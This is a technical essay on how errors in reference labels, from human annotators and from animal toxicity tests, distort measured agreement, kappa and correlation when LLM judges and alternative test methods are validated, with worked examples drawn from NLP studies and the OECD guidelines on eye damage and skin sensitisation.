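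The self-check removed about 23% of the observed disagreement, assuming the disagreement expected by chance stayed roughly constant. That disagreement probably came from real mistakes. The gain from checking colleagues' labels is harder to interpret, because deleting labels that other people reject raises agreement even if those labels were legitimate minority readings.

Both studies used disputed sentence pairs from the same collection, MultiNLI. In the two-week study, about two thirds of the disagreement on these pairs also appeared within a single person, but the labels that VariErr annotators took back accounted for less than a quarter of the disagreement in that study. This suggests that many changed answers are arbitrary choices between labels the person would defend. The comparison is rough because having to explain every label probably prevented some careless mistakes in VariErr.

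### Borderline labels and middle categories

In toxicology, mild results repeat much less often than clear ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether the same is true of human preferences. Participants compared two chatbot answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One of the answers drew on personal information about them. They said which answer they preferred and whether it was "much" or "slightly" better. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

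They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Strong preferences repeated in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) and slight ones in 17 of 29 (58.6%). That difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. Random answers would match a first preference 41% of the time rather than 50%, because people could also answer "about the same", which counted as a mismatch. This assumes ties are as common as in the main dataset, where they made up about 18% of judgments. So slight preferences contain some information, but not much.

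Human labelling only partly resembles the Draize test. A mild eye result counts as repeated only if it falls in the same narrow category again, while a slight preference counts even if it becomes a strong one. Mild irritants are also rare among chemicals, but borderline items can be very common in human labelling.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical distribution to toxicity labels for 107,620 social media comments. In their fit, comments that half of people would call toxic are about one and a half times as common as comments that a tenth of people would call toxic. With only two labels, "toxic" and "not toxic", the evenly split comments are mixed in with the clear cases under both, and users can't tell from the label which comments are disputed.

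### Experts and crowd workers

There is little evidence that hiring experts produces more consistent labels. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with human judgments in 20 datasets. On graded scales, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. The researchers speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria.

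The comparison doesn't show which group is more reliable. Experts and non-experts mostly judged different tasks, and the expert tasks may have been harder. The number of raters could also matter, since an average of several people's scores varies less by chance than one person's score. The DICES-350 conversations had both expert and crowd labels, but GPT-4o's kappa was negative against both (−0.20 for experts and −0.22 for the crowd), so those results don't show which group is more reliable either.

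They also estimated how well a single person agrees with the combined human judgment, as an upper bound for models. The estimate was a kappa of only 0.32 for crowd ratings of DICES-350 and a correlation of 0.81 for English–German translations. Models can exceed this bound, however. On recipe quality, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.78 with the combined judgment, against 0.65 for a single person. A model can beat one person at predicting an average because that person's ratings are noisy.

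### How many raters each item needs

Benchmark designers with a fixed budget have to choose between more items and more raters per item. Pandita and colleagues used simulations to study this choice, and two of them, Korn and Welty, summarised the results for Google in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026).

For each item, the simulator draws a distribution of opinion based on one of five sets of human labels, covering toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. It then draws labels from 1 to 500 imaginary raters per item, for a total of 100 to 50,000 labels across all items. Model A's labels come from the same distribution as the raters' labels, while model B's distribution contains 10–40% noise. The simulator repeats this 1,000 times and tests whether A's advantage over B is statistically significant.

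For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten raters per item. The usual one to five raters were often too few. A budget of 1,000 labels could cover 1,000 items once each, or 50 items with 20 raters each. The best split depended on the measure. Adding items generally helped more when the simulator scored models against the majority label, while adding raters helped more when it compared the models' answers with the full range of human opinion.

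These numbers may not apply directly to judges. Each simulated model gave as many answers per item as there were raters, while a judge often gives just one. The researchers also checked their distributions only against the overall percentage of each label, not against how much items differ from one another.

That second point matters because variation between items determines how much raters agree. In a Dirichlet model like this one, agreement beyond chance is $1/(1+\sum_m \alpha_m)$, where the $\alpha_m$ are the fitted parameters. This gives 0.27 for toxicity and 0.10 for DICES, which is half the value that Omar and colleagues measured with a version of alpha for ordered labels. For the job-related tweets it is below 0.001, so the simulated raters agree about as often as they would by chance. Real people surely agree more than that when asked what a tweet is about. If the simulated raters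 disagree too much, the simulation may exaggerate how many raters are needed.

There is a simpler way to check the advice. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing estimates how closely the average label from $K$ raters would correlate with the average from $K$ other raters:

$$r_K = \frac{K\alpha}{1+(K-1)\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the agreement between individual raters. A correlation of 0.8 would require about 16 raters at the DICES $\alpha$ of 0.20, 11 at MultiPref's 0.28 and 3 at SummEval's 0.60. Ten or more raters therefore seem reasonable for safety and preference judgments, but excessive for tasks on which people mostly agree.

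### Repeating a whole evaluation

Even if individual labels are unreliable, averages over many items may still rank AI systems consistently. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that researchers rarely check this. In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) examined three evaluations, each repeated by two teams under closely matched conditions. In all three cases, one repeat agreed with the original and the other contradicted it.

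Huidrom and Belz gave the same tasks to groups of three or four open-weight models, replacing each human rater with a model. The table gives correlations with the original study's average scores for each system, counting human-written text as a system:

| Task | Systems | Agreeing repeat | Contradicting repeat | Model groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 | 1.00 | −0.54 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
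| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 7 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Coherence of basketball summaries | 5 | 0.93 | −0.57 | 0.96 to 0.98 |

Each time, the models' evaluations agreed with the original study and the repeat that matched it. Huidrom and Belz conclude that those results are probably the reliable ones, and that a varied set of models can be a sanity check when human evaluations conflict.

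The high correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. The fact-checking comparison has only three systems. Loakman and Lin (2024), one of the teams that repeated it, asked people to rank one human-written explanation and two generated ones for each of 40 inputs. For the meeting summaries, most of the agreement arises because everyone gave the human-written summary a much higher score. Without that summary, the models' correlations with the original fall to between 0.21 and 0.57, while the human repeat that agreed with the original still reaches 0.88. The models were good at distinguishing human summaries from generated ones but much worse at reproducing people's ranking of the generated ones.

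Agreement among the models is also weak evidence that they are right. The nine groups that judged meeting summaries were different combinations of the same six models, so the groups shared many members. The models may make the same error as the original raters, such as preferring fluent but uninformative text.

The method is more useful for spotting results that need rechecking. In the contradicting repeat of the meeting study, the human-written summary scored 2.40 out of 5, below two of the generated ones. Huidrom and Belz suspect that a coding error matched scores to the wrong summaries. For the basketball study, they suggest that someone accidentally reversed the sign of the scores. A reversed sign can't be the whole explanation, because undoing it for the coherence scores would put the human-written summaries third out of five, behind a system that the original raters ranked fourth.

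Thomson, Reiter and Belz, in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, found flaws in every experiment they selected for repetition, such as loading the wrong system outputs or excluding participants ad hoc. Two evaluations can therefore contradict each other even if their raters would have agreed. In the fact-checking study, the original script for calculating the scores was unavailable, and the two teams got different scores when they recalculated them from the same raw responses.

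## Theory: what errors in the reference do to a measured score

Suppose every item has one right answer, "yes" or "no". A judge is right with probability $a$ and a human rater with probability $r$, and their errors are independent, so an item that one of them gets wrong is no harder for the other. They give the same label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = ar + (1-a)(1-r)$$

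Let $r$ be 0.85. A perfect judge then agrees with the rater 85% of the time, because they differ whenever the rater is wrong. A judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with the rater 78% of the time. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time agree with each other 74.5% of the time.

The rater's errors also shrink the differences between judges. Each additional percentage point of a judge's accuracy adds only $2r-1$, or 0.7, points of agreement. At $r = 0.5$ the rater is right only by chance, and every judge scores 50%.

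You can also estimate how accurate raters are from how often they agree. If two equally good raters agree with probability $p$, each is right with probability $(1+\sqrt{2p-1})/2$. The 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench would make each person right about 89% of the time, so a perfect judge would score about 89% against one person. This assumes that every pair of answers has a right verdict, which is doubtful for preferences.

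Real errors are rarely this simple. A rater may miss hazards more often than they raise false alarms, and statisticians use latent class models to estimate the two rates separately. Some items also have more than one correct label. But the simple case is enough to test some common claims.

### Human–human agreement is not a ceiling

Many researchers treat human–human agreement as the highest score a model could reach. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), found no evidence for this and identified 20 systems in six papers that had scored higher. The formula shows how this can happen, because human–human agreement compares two sets of labels that both contain human error, and replacing one person with a very accurate judge leaves human error in only one set. A judge's score is therefore not suspicious just because it exceeds human–human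 agreement.

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators labeling items of varying difficulty. Each annotator says "yes" with a probability that depends on the item, so they are nearly certain about some items and nearly guessing on others. The researchers trained a simple model on 1,000 of these labels and tested it on 100 new items. Its average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, while the annotators had a kappa of only 0.16 with each other. The model's kappa was higher because it always gives the label that the annotators are more likely to give, while each annotator sometimes gives the other one.

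They then tried 54 combinations of settings, varying how noisy the annotators were, how much they differed in strictness, and how much of the relevant information the model could see. In 46 of them, the model agreed with the humans more than the humans agreed with each other. In the other eight, the model lacked information that the annotators used, and in seven of those its answers were also partly random.

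The model's lead was larger when one annotator was stricter than the other, because the model learned a compromise between them. There may then be no fact about which annotator is right. So a judge can exceed human–human agreement by being more accurate than people, or just by being closer to the middle of their opinions.

Richie and colleagues suspect that the belief in a ceiling persisted because older models were too weak to exceed it. Human agreement also had a correlation of 0.48 with model scores in their simulations, which is easy to mistake for a limit.

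### Can a new method beat a repeat animal test?

Toxicologists make a similar claim about alternative methods. Lee, Corley and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing New Approach Methodologies (NAMs) for Tobacco Harm Reduction*, note that repeat animal studies agree less than 85% of the time even when results are classed only as toxic or non-toxic. They call it "unrealistic to expect" a new method to agree with the animal test more often than repeat animal tests agree with each other. Karmaus and colleagues likewise treat the precision of a repeat study as the most one can expect from a new method.

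This is wrong if taken literally. If repeat studies agree 85% of the time, the formula implies that each study gives the animal test's usual result for that chemical about 92% of the time. A method that always predicted the usual result would therefore match a single study 92% of the time, 7 points more than a repeat study would.

The claim makes more sense as a rule about what regulators can fairly require. A method as accurate as the animal test would score 85%, and a regulator who demanded 95% would reject even a perfect method. But treating 85% as a maximum is a mistake, because then nobody can tell a method that equals the animal test from a better one.

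The same reasoning applies to doses. Suppose a study's result differs from the true value by a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a new method's error has standard deviation $\tau$. If the errors are independent and average zero, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the method and the study is $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$. For repeat-dose studies, $\sigma$ is about half a log unit. A repeat study would then typically differ from the original by 0.71 log units. A method with $\tau = 0.3$ would differ from it by 0.58, and a perfect method by 0.5.

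Kolmar and Grulke (2021), in *The effect of noise on the predictive limit of QSAR models*, tested the claim that experimental error sets a hard limit on the accuracy of QSAR models, which predict a chemical's properties from its structure. They took eight datasets, ranging from quantum-mechanical calculations to LD50s, and treated the recorded values as true. They added increasing amounts of random noise, trained models on the noisy values, and measured the models' errors on held-out chemicals against both the noisy and the original values.

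For the LD50s, each additional 0.1 log units of noise raised the apparent error by 0.043 to 0.048 log units, depending on the algorithm, but raised the error against the original values by at most 0.008. Kolmar and Grulke conclude that noise limits how well researchers can measure a model's accuracy more than it limits the accuracy itself.

Part of this result was inevitable, because independent noise in the test values increases the apparent error of any model, even one that predicts the average for every chemical. Some of the toxicity models were hardly better than that, so noisy training data could not make them much worse. The quantum-mechanical data are better evidence, because the models predicted them well and the models' true error still rose slowly as noise increased. At high noise levels, those predictions must have been closer to the original values than the training data were.

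A developer can often compensate for noisy training data by collecting more of it. But as *Characterizing Uncertainty in Machine Learning for Chemistry* (2023) points out, more training data cannot remove the effect of noise in the test data on the score.

All of this concerns random error. A method that predicts human effects perfectly will still be marked wrong where rabbits' eyes react differently from people's, no matter how many rabbit tests agree.

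### Spearman's formula for graded scores

When judges and people give graded scores, evaluators often report a correlation, and random errors lower that too. Charles Spearman showed how to correct for this in 1904, as Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in historical Perspective*, recounts. The formula for the effect, called attenuation, is

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_J R_H}$$

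where $R_J$ and $R_H$ are the reliabilities of the judge's and the human's scores. Reliability here means the share of the variation in the scores that is not random error. If two people are equally reliable and differ only by random error, it equals the correlation between them.

Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* shows why the correlation between two sets of scores falls when they contain errors unrelated to the true scores and to each other. Such errors leave the covariance unchanged but increase the spread of each set, and the correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads. Labelling 10,000 items instead of 100 gives a more precise estimate of this lowered correlation but doesn't correct it.

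Suppose two people's scores have a correlation of 0.60. A judge that tracks the true scores perfectly, with no random error, would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.60}$, or 0.77, with one person's scores. A judge with a true correlation of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.95 would have a correlation of 0.68, which is still higher than the correlation between the two people. The average of three people's scores has a reliability of 0.82 by the Spearman–Brown formula, so the perfect judge would have a correlation of 0.90 with that average.

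The formula can also show when noisy labels do not explain a judge's low score. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored the same 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Random error this small would barely lower a judge's correlation with their average score, so a substantial disagreement would be due to the judge rather than to noise in the labels.

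Dividing an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_J R_H}$ gives an estimate of the true one, but only if the reliabilities measure the right kind of error. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade 180 science answers against ten-point checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. KR-20, a common reliability measure, was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. The judge's total scores correlated at 0.921 with the correct totals. Correcting 0.921 with those two reliabilities gives 1.76, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

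KR-20 measures whether the items on a checklist rank the answers consistently, so it can be low even when every verdict is correct. It also depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 even though the judge's error rate stayed the same. Reliability between human raters also depends on how much the rated items differ, so it isn't safe to use a reliability figure from a varied dataset to correct a correlation from a uniform one.

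### What a majority vote adds

Combining several raters reduces random error. With three independent raters who are each right with probability $r$, the majority is right with probability $r^3 + 3r^2(1-r)$. For $r = 0.85$ this is 0.939, and with five raters it is 0.973. The table shows how often different labellers would agree with these references:

| Labeller | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
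|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 85.0% | 93.9% | 97.3% |
| 90% accurate judge | 78.0% | 85.1% | 87.9% |
| Another 85% accurate rater | 74.5% | 80.7% | 83.1% |

A better reference raises every score and widens the gaps between them. It also makes it unfair to compare a judge's agreement with the reference to two people's agreement with each other, as is common. A judge that is only as good as one person would agree with the majority vote of three people 80.7% of the time, while two people would agree with each other 74.5% of the time. An evaluator who compares these numbers would wrongly conclude that the judge is better than people.

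The opposite mistake is to score a person against a majority that includes that person's own vote. An 85% accurate rater would agree with such a three-person majority 87.3% of the time and look better than the 90% accurate judge. A fair test scores both the judge and the person against the same set of other people.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored 168 images. The judge's weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.729 with the human majority, while pairs of people averaged 0.531. Most of that gap could come from the majority being a better reference than one person, since the judge's kappa with each person separately was only 0.532 to 0.581.

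The paper also reports that the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.698 with the average of all four people's scores, while each person's scores had a correlation of 0.587 to 0.657 with the average of the other three. Averaging four people instead of three gives the judge a small advantage, and choosing images evenly across the judge's own scores probably gives it another. The results support the paper's conclusion that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable, but they are weak evidence that the judge is better than a person.

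These gains from voting depend on raters making independent errors. Suppose instead that 10% of the items are traps, which each rater gets right only 20% of the time, and that each rater gets the other items right 92.2% of the time. Each rater is still right 85% of the time overall. But the majority is right only 89.5% of the time with three raters and 90.2% with five. With more raters, its accuracy falls towards 90%, because the majority becomes wrong on every trap. If every rater got the same 15% of items wrong, voting would add nothing.

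Traps also make the raters look more consistent. In this example, two people agree 83.9% of the time instead of 74.5%, even though a majority vote of the raters is less accurate than before. A perfect judge would still agree with one person 85% of the time, barely more often than a second person would.

### When the judge shares the raters' mistakes

For two labels, the agreement formula can be rewritten without assuming independence. If the judge is wrong on a share $e_J$ of items, the rater on a share $e_R$, and both on a share $w$, then

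$$P(\text{agree}) = 1 - e_J - e_R + 2w$$

Errors that they share count as agreement. Here are four judges compared with a rater who is wrong on 15% of items:

| Judge | Judge's errors | Errors shared with the rater | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Errs independently | 10% | 1.5% | 78% |
| Mostly repeats the rater's errors | 20% | 12% | 89% |
| Copies the rater | 15% | 15% | 100% |

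A judge that is wrong on a fifth of the items can score higher than one that is always right, if it shares the errors in the reference labels. Taking a majority vote doesn't fix this when all the raters are wrong on the same 15% of items. A judge that copies their labels will still score 100%, while one that is always right will score 85%.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) show in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that a model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the reference if, on the items the reference gets wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right label as to repeat the mistake. With two labels, a judge meets this condition if it is right on at least half of those items. The first two judges in the table meet it and the other two don't.

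Xu and colleagues also show that the raters' average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of the average agreement between them, provided that one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. This limit is approximate when there are few raters. Agreement of 74.5% gives a limit of about 86%, just above the 85% accuracy in the running example. They count a model as better than the average person if it agrees with the majority more often than this limit. In the example with three raters, a judge would need to be about 91% accurate to pass this test.

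They applied this to models that classify sentiment or decide whether one sentence implies another, and found some that were probably better than the average annotator. But that conclusion depends on the condition about mistakes, which nobody can check without knowing the right answers. Models trained on human labels seem especially likely to violate it, because they can learn the annotators' mistakes.

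Researchers can at least use simulations to test how well a validation method works when raters share errors. The right answers in a simulation are known, so researchers can see whether the method still picks the right judges. Omar and colleagues simulate raters who choose the same tempting wrong label in half of their mistakes.

### When a judge merely matches human agreement

If errors are independent and all items are equally hard, a judge that agrees with people as often as people agree with each other is exactly as accurate as they are. Without those assumptions, the judge may be better or worse. Evaluators often don't check them. For example, *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that judge–human agreement matched or exceeded human–human agreement on every measure in a sample of 80 examples, and takes this as support for using its judges in place of people.

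The overall agreement figure can hide a judge's poor performance on clear items. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) show this in *Beyond correlation* with a judge that labels at random. When two people disagree on an item, a third label can't make agreement any worse. A dataset with many disputed items therefore makes even a random judge look similar to human labellers, and the judge's weakness appears only on items where people agree.

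They tested Claude 3 Sonnet on two collections of sentence pairs, MultiNLI and SNLI, each with five human labels per pair:

| | MultiNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Alpha between the model and the human majority | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Pairs on which all five people agreed | 58% | 55% |
| Model's agreement with people on those pairs | 89% | 80% |

Elangovan and colleagues compare the last row with the perfect agreement between people on the same pairs, and conclude that the model's similarity to people is largely an illusion. That conclusion is too harsh, because the researchers selected these pairs for perfect human agreement, and a sixth person would not have agreed with the other five on every pair either.

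Their figures allow a fairer comparison, using only the pairs on which four of the five people, chosen at random, agree. On MultiNLI, the fifth person gave the same label as those four about 92% of the time, and the model did so about 88% of the time. On SNLI, the figures were about 91% and 80%. The model was therefore nearly as good as another person on MultiNLI but 11 points worse on SNLI, although the alphas differed by only 0.05.

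*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports a more extreme case. The judge and the experts used four labels to classify what happened to a model's original claim after a user challenged it. The judge had a kappa of 0.52 with an expert, close to the 0.54 between two experts. Yet when both experts chose the same label, the judge agreed with them only 44.9% of the time. A kappa of 0.52 requires raw agreement of at least 52%, so the judge agreed less often on the items where the experts agreed than on the sample as a whole.

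Independent errors would produce the opposite pattern, since items on which two experts agree are usually easier. The judge may have understood the four labels differently from the experts. When the researchers reduced the labels to whether the model kept or dropped its claim, agreement rose to 85.2%. However, the samples differ because only 100 of the 320 items had a second expert label.

### Rare labels

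In the simple model, the share of true positives has no effect on raw agreement, but it has a large effect on kappa. The 85% accurate raters always agree on 74.5% of items, and a perfect judge always agrees with one of them on 85%. Their kappas are:

| True positives | Positives according to a rater | Kappa, two raters | Kappa, perfect judge and one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
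| 20% | 29.0% | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 22.0% | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 18.5% | 0.15 | 0.31 |

Kappa falls because raters become more likely to agree on "no" by chance. At 5% positives, two raters who labelled at random at the same overall rates would agree on 70% of items. A fixed threshold such as 0.70 is therefore much harder to meet on some datasets than on others, and with 5% positives and raters like these, even a perfect judge would fail it.

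Real labels can be very lopsided too. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) discusses a veterinary study in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Both answered "yes" for 52 of those 53, and their kappa was only 0.18.

Some statisticians see this as a defect of kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* (2024) explains that raters may agree on "yes" so often because they correctly recognise that most cases are positive, but kappa gives no credit for that skill. The low kappa in the table reflects a real problem, though, because when only 5% of items are positive, fewer than one in four of a rater's "yes" labels is correct.

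Measured sensitivity falls as well. Suppose the reference for 2,000 chemicals, 100 of them truly hazardous, is an animal test that is 85% accurate on both hazardous and harmless chemicals. The test correctly flags 85 hazardous chemicals and wrongly flags 285 harmless ones, for a total of 370. A perfect new method would flag only 85 of those 370, so its measured sensitivity would be 23%. Its measured specificity would be 99% and its balanced accuracy 61%.

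## Choosing and cleaning the reference standard

Errors in the reference lower the score of even a perfect method, so toxicologists now try to remove them before they test a new method. The OECD has done this for two guidelines on defined approaches, Guideline 467 for eye damage and Guideline 497 for skin allergy. A defined approach is a fixed rule that combines several non-animal results into one hazard prediction without expert judgment.

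### Eye damage: why a chemical got its class

Most of the eye data come from a database that Barroso and colleagues compiled from 681 Draize studies on 634 chemicals. For each study they recorded the "driver of classification", the effect that put the chemical in its GHS category. One Category 1 chemical may cloud the cornea badly within three days, while another causes a milder injury that hasn't healed by day 21. A reference set needs both kinds of chemical, because a laboratory method that detects only immediate damage could miss the second.

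OECD's *Supporting Document for Evaluation and Review of Test Guideline 467* (2022) ranks the drivers of classification by importance. For Category 1, they are a mean corneal opacity of at least 3 over the first three days, opacity that lasts until day 21, and an opacity score of 4 at any time. For Category 2, they are a mean opacity of at least 1 and a mean conjunctival redness of at least 2. The selection rules allow only a few borderline No Category chemicals, those for which at least one rabbit crossed a threshold.

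The effect also had to appear in at least 60% of the rabbits, or two out of three or four out of six. The GHS has the same requirement for average scores over the first three days, but one rabbit is enough if the damage lasts or the opacity reaches 4. The reference set is therefore stricter about Category 1 than regulators' classification rules.

Barroso and colleagues argue that a result from a single rabbit is weak evidence. In 25 Category 1 studies, opacity lasted in only a minority of the rabbits, and the early scores looked like those of Category 2 chemicals. They suspect that scratching, infection or differences in exposure caused many of these injuries. In the study of 1,4-dimethylbenzene, one rabbit in six developed severe opacity on day 7 while the other five recovered. Without that rabbit, the chemical would have needed no label.

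A single rabbit can determine a study's classification of a chemical, as happened with ethanol. Of the four ethanol studies in the database, one gave Category 1, two gave Category 2, and the last ended too early for a firm class but pointed to at least Category 2. The Category 1 result came from lasting opacity in one of six rabbits. OECD excluded ethanol, along with other chemicals whose repeat studies gave conflicting classes.

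Suppose each rabbit has a one-in-six chance of lasting damage. Under the GHS rule, the substance would be classified as Category 1 in 42% of three-rabbit studies and 67% of six-rabbit studies. Under the 60% rule, it would be classified as Category 1 in only 7% of three-rabbit studies. The 60% rule makes the classification much more repeatable by ignoring rare but permanent damage, which a regulator may have good reason to care about.

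Excluding chemicals whose repeat studies conflict catches only some of the unreliable labels, because only 42 of the 634 chemicals had more than one study. Of the 41 whose repeats could be compared, eight got different categories in different studies, even with 2A and 2B counted as one. If the other chemicals are similar, a second study would put about a fifth of them in a different category, but nobody can tell which ones. The 60% rule probably removes some of these.

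The rules also came too late to keep three chemicals, which the database marks as "should not be used", out of the training set for one or both defined approaches. In the study of one of these chemicals, opacity reached 4 on the first day but had disappeared by day 3 in two of the three rabbits.

### Skin allergy: from 196 candidates to 168

The list for Guideline 497 began with 128 substances from Cosmetics Europe, a trade association. OECD's expert group removed substances with a variable or unclear composition and added others, mainly to include more chemicals that were negative in the LLNA (Herzler, Abedini and colleagues, 2024, *Use of human predictive patch test (HPPT) data*). According to an OECD annex (2026), the number of negatives rose from 11 to 33. The final list had 196 substances.

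OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) gives the rules for accepting an LLNA study. The laboratory had to follow the essentials of the standard procedure and report each concentration with its stimulation index. The rules excluded studies of natural extracts and studies that treated the skin with a detergent first.

A weak sensitiser can look harmless at a low dose, so negative results also had to come from tests with a highest concentration of at least 50%, unless the laboratory had a valid reason to stop earlier. For positive results, the main difficulty was an EC3 outside the range of tested concentrations. *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation* (Casati, Asturiol and colleagues, 2022) describes the conditions for trusting such an estimate. For example, the estimate had to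 be more than a tenth of the closest tested concentration, and the lowest measured index had to be below 5.

If a chemical had several accepted studies, the group combined them with a "median-like location parameter". When more than half the studies were positive, this was the median, with negative studies ranked above every EC3. Otherwise, the group first dropped any negative study whose highest tested concentration was below the median EC3 of the positive studies, then took the median of the rest. If positives and negatives were tied, the group used the highest EC3.

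Suppose a chemical has five accepted studies. Two are positive, with EC3s of 30% and 40%, two are negative up to 50%, and one is negative but stops at 25% because higher doses harmed the mice. The median EC3 of the positive studies is 35%, so the study that stopped at 25% is excluded. The remaining studies are tied, and the chemical is classified as a weak sensitiser with an EC3 of 40%. Under a plain majority vote, it would have been a non-sensitiser by three to two.

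These rules gave a clear class to 168 of the 196 chemicals, of which 135 were sensitisers and 33 were non-sensitisers. The group could also classify 123 of the sensitisers as strong (38) or weak (85). It kept a separate classification that marks borderline cases. In that classification, 31 chemicals fall between "weak sensitiser" and "no classification", and another 31 have a clear "no classification".

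The 168 chemicals are a poor sample of marketed substances. About 80% of them are sensitisers, while OECD's *Analysis of LLNA reference data to conclude on predictivity of alternative methods* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20% for marketed substances. A method that correctly identified 80% of sensitisers and 50% of non-sensitisers would misclassify 26% of chemicals in a set with 80% sensitisers, but 44% in a set with 20%. This is one reason to report sensitivity and specificity separately. The defined approaches had balanced accuracies of 80–84% against these LLNA classes.

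### A second reference from human patch tests

The same expert group built a reference from old tests on people. In a human predictive patch test, volunteers wear patches containing a chemical several times over a period of days or weeks. After a rest of 10–14 days they wear another patch, and an allergic reaction to it suggests that the earlier patches sensitised them. Strickland, Abedini and colleagues (2023), in *A database of human predictive patch test data for skin sensitization*, collected 2,277 such tests, most of them from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s. They gave each test a reliability score:

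| Score | Information available | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All important details, from the original report | 14.0% |
| 2 | All important details, some from works the report cites | 4.0% |
| 3 | Some details inferred from other publications | 71.6% |
| 4 | Some details missing, but concentration or dose known | 9.5% |
| 5 | Neither concentration nor dose known | 1.0% |

The score rates how complete a test's report is, not how well the laboratory ran the test. Strickland and colleagues could obtain only 33 of the 837 original reports. They found citations to papers that contained no original data, and values that didn't match the source. They dropped the tests with a score of 5, leaving 1,366 substances, of which 77.5% had only one test.

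Negative results were the biggest problem. In 1,650 of the 2,255 remaining tests, nobody became allergic, but Herzler and colleagues accepted only 69 of these (4.2%) as clear negatives. Most of the others used too low a concentration to rule out weak sensitisation, perhaps because researchers didn't want to give volunteers an allergy or only wanted to check that a product was safe as sold.

The cut-off for a clear negative was a concentration of 25%, unless experts judged that the highest achievable concentration was lower. To choose the cut-off, Herzler and colleagues divided the concentration in each positive test by the number of people sensitised, to roughly estimate the concentration that would sensitise one person. This estimate was 25% or lower in 99% of the positive tests. The cut-off depends heavily on how a positive test is defined. If they had instead estimated the concentration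 that sensitises 5% of the volunteers, the same procedure would have given a cut-off of 99%.

For substances with several tests, the results were combined in three ways: an average score, the median-like method and a modified version of it. All three agreed on whether a substance was a sensitiser, and they agreed on its strength in at least 97% of cases. The choice among them therefore matters little, but their agreement doesn't show that the classes are right, because all three use the same tests. For eight of the 196 substances on OECD's list, experts settled the class by discussion.

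The result was a human classification for 66 chemicals, 56 of which also had a clear LLNA class. The two references agreed on 46 of the 56, or 82%. Both classed most of these chemicals as sensitisers, so they would have agreed on 78% by chance, and kappa is only 0.19. Herzler and colleagues say that nobody can decide which reference is true. Human data are preferred under the GHS, but the patch tests are variable and the LLNA is highly standardised.

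### An error that more mouse tests would not fix

Nine of the 56 chemicals were non-sensitisers in people, and the LLNA classed only two of those nine correctly. Natsch, Kleinstreuer and Asturiol (2023), in *Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals*, suspected that the errors were concentrated among fat-soluble chemicals. They drew the line at a logP of 3.5, which means that a chemical's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, is about 3,000 times its concentration in water. They used the patch-test classes and also a larger set of published expert judgments that took account of clinical cases and everyday use:

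| Human data | Chemicals | LLNA positives that were non-sensitisers in people | Human non-sensitisers the LLNA got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch tests | Fat-soluble | 5 of 11 | 1 of 6 |
| Patch tests | Others | 2 of 40 | 1 of 3 |
| Expert judgments | Fat-soluble | 9 of 24 | 1 of 10 |
| Expert judgments | Others | 8 of 60 | 10 of 18 |

Natsch and colleagues put most weight on the LLNA positives, but those figures exaggerate the difference between fat-soluble chemicals and the others. Half of the fat-soluble chemicals with patch tests were harmless, compared with 3 of the 44 others. A group with more harmless chemicals will have more false positives even if the test is equally accurate in both groups. The last column avoids this problem. Its patch-test numbers are too small to show anything, but in the larger set the LLNA was right on 10% of fat-soluble non-sensitisers and 56% of the others.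 If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. However, the experts did not fully document how they reached their judgments.

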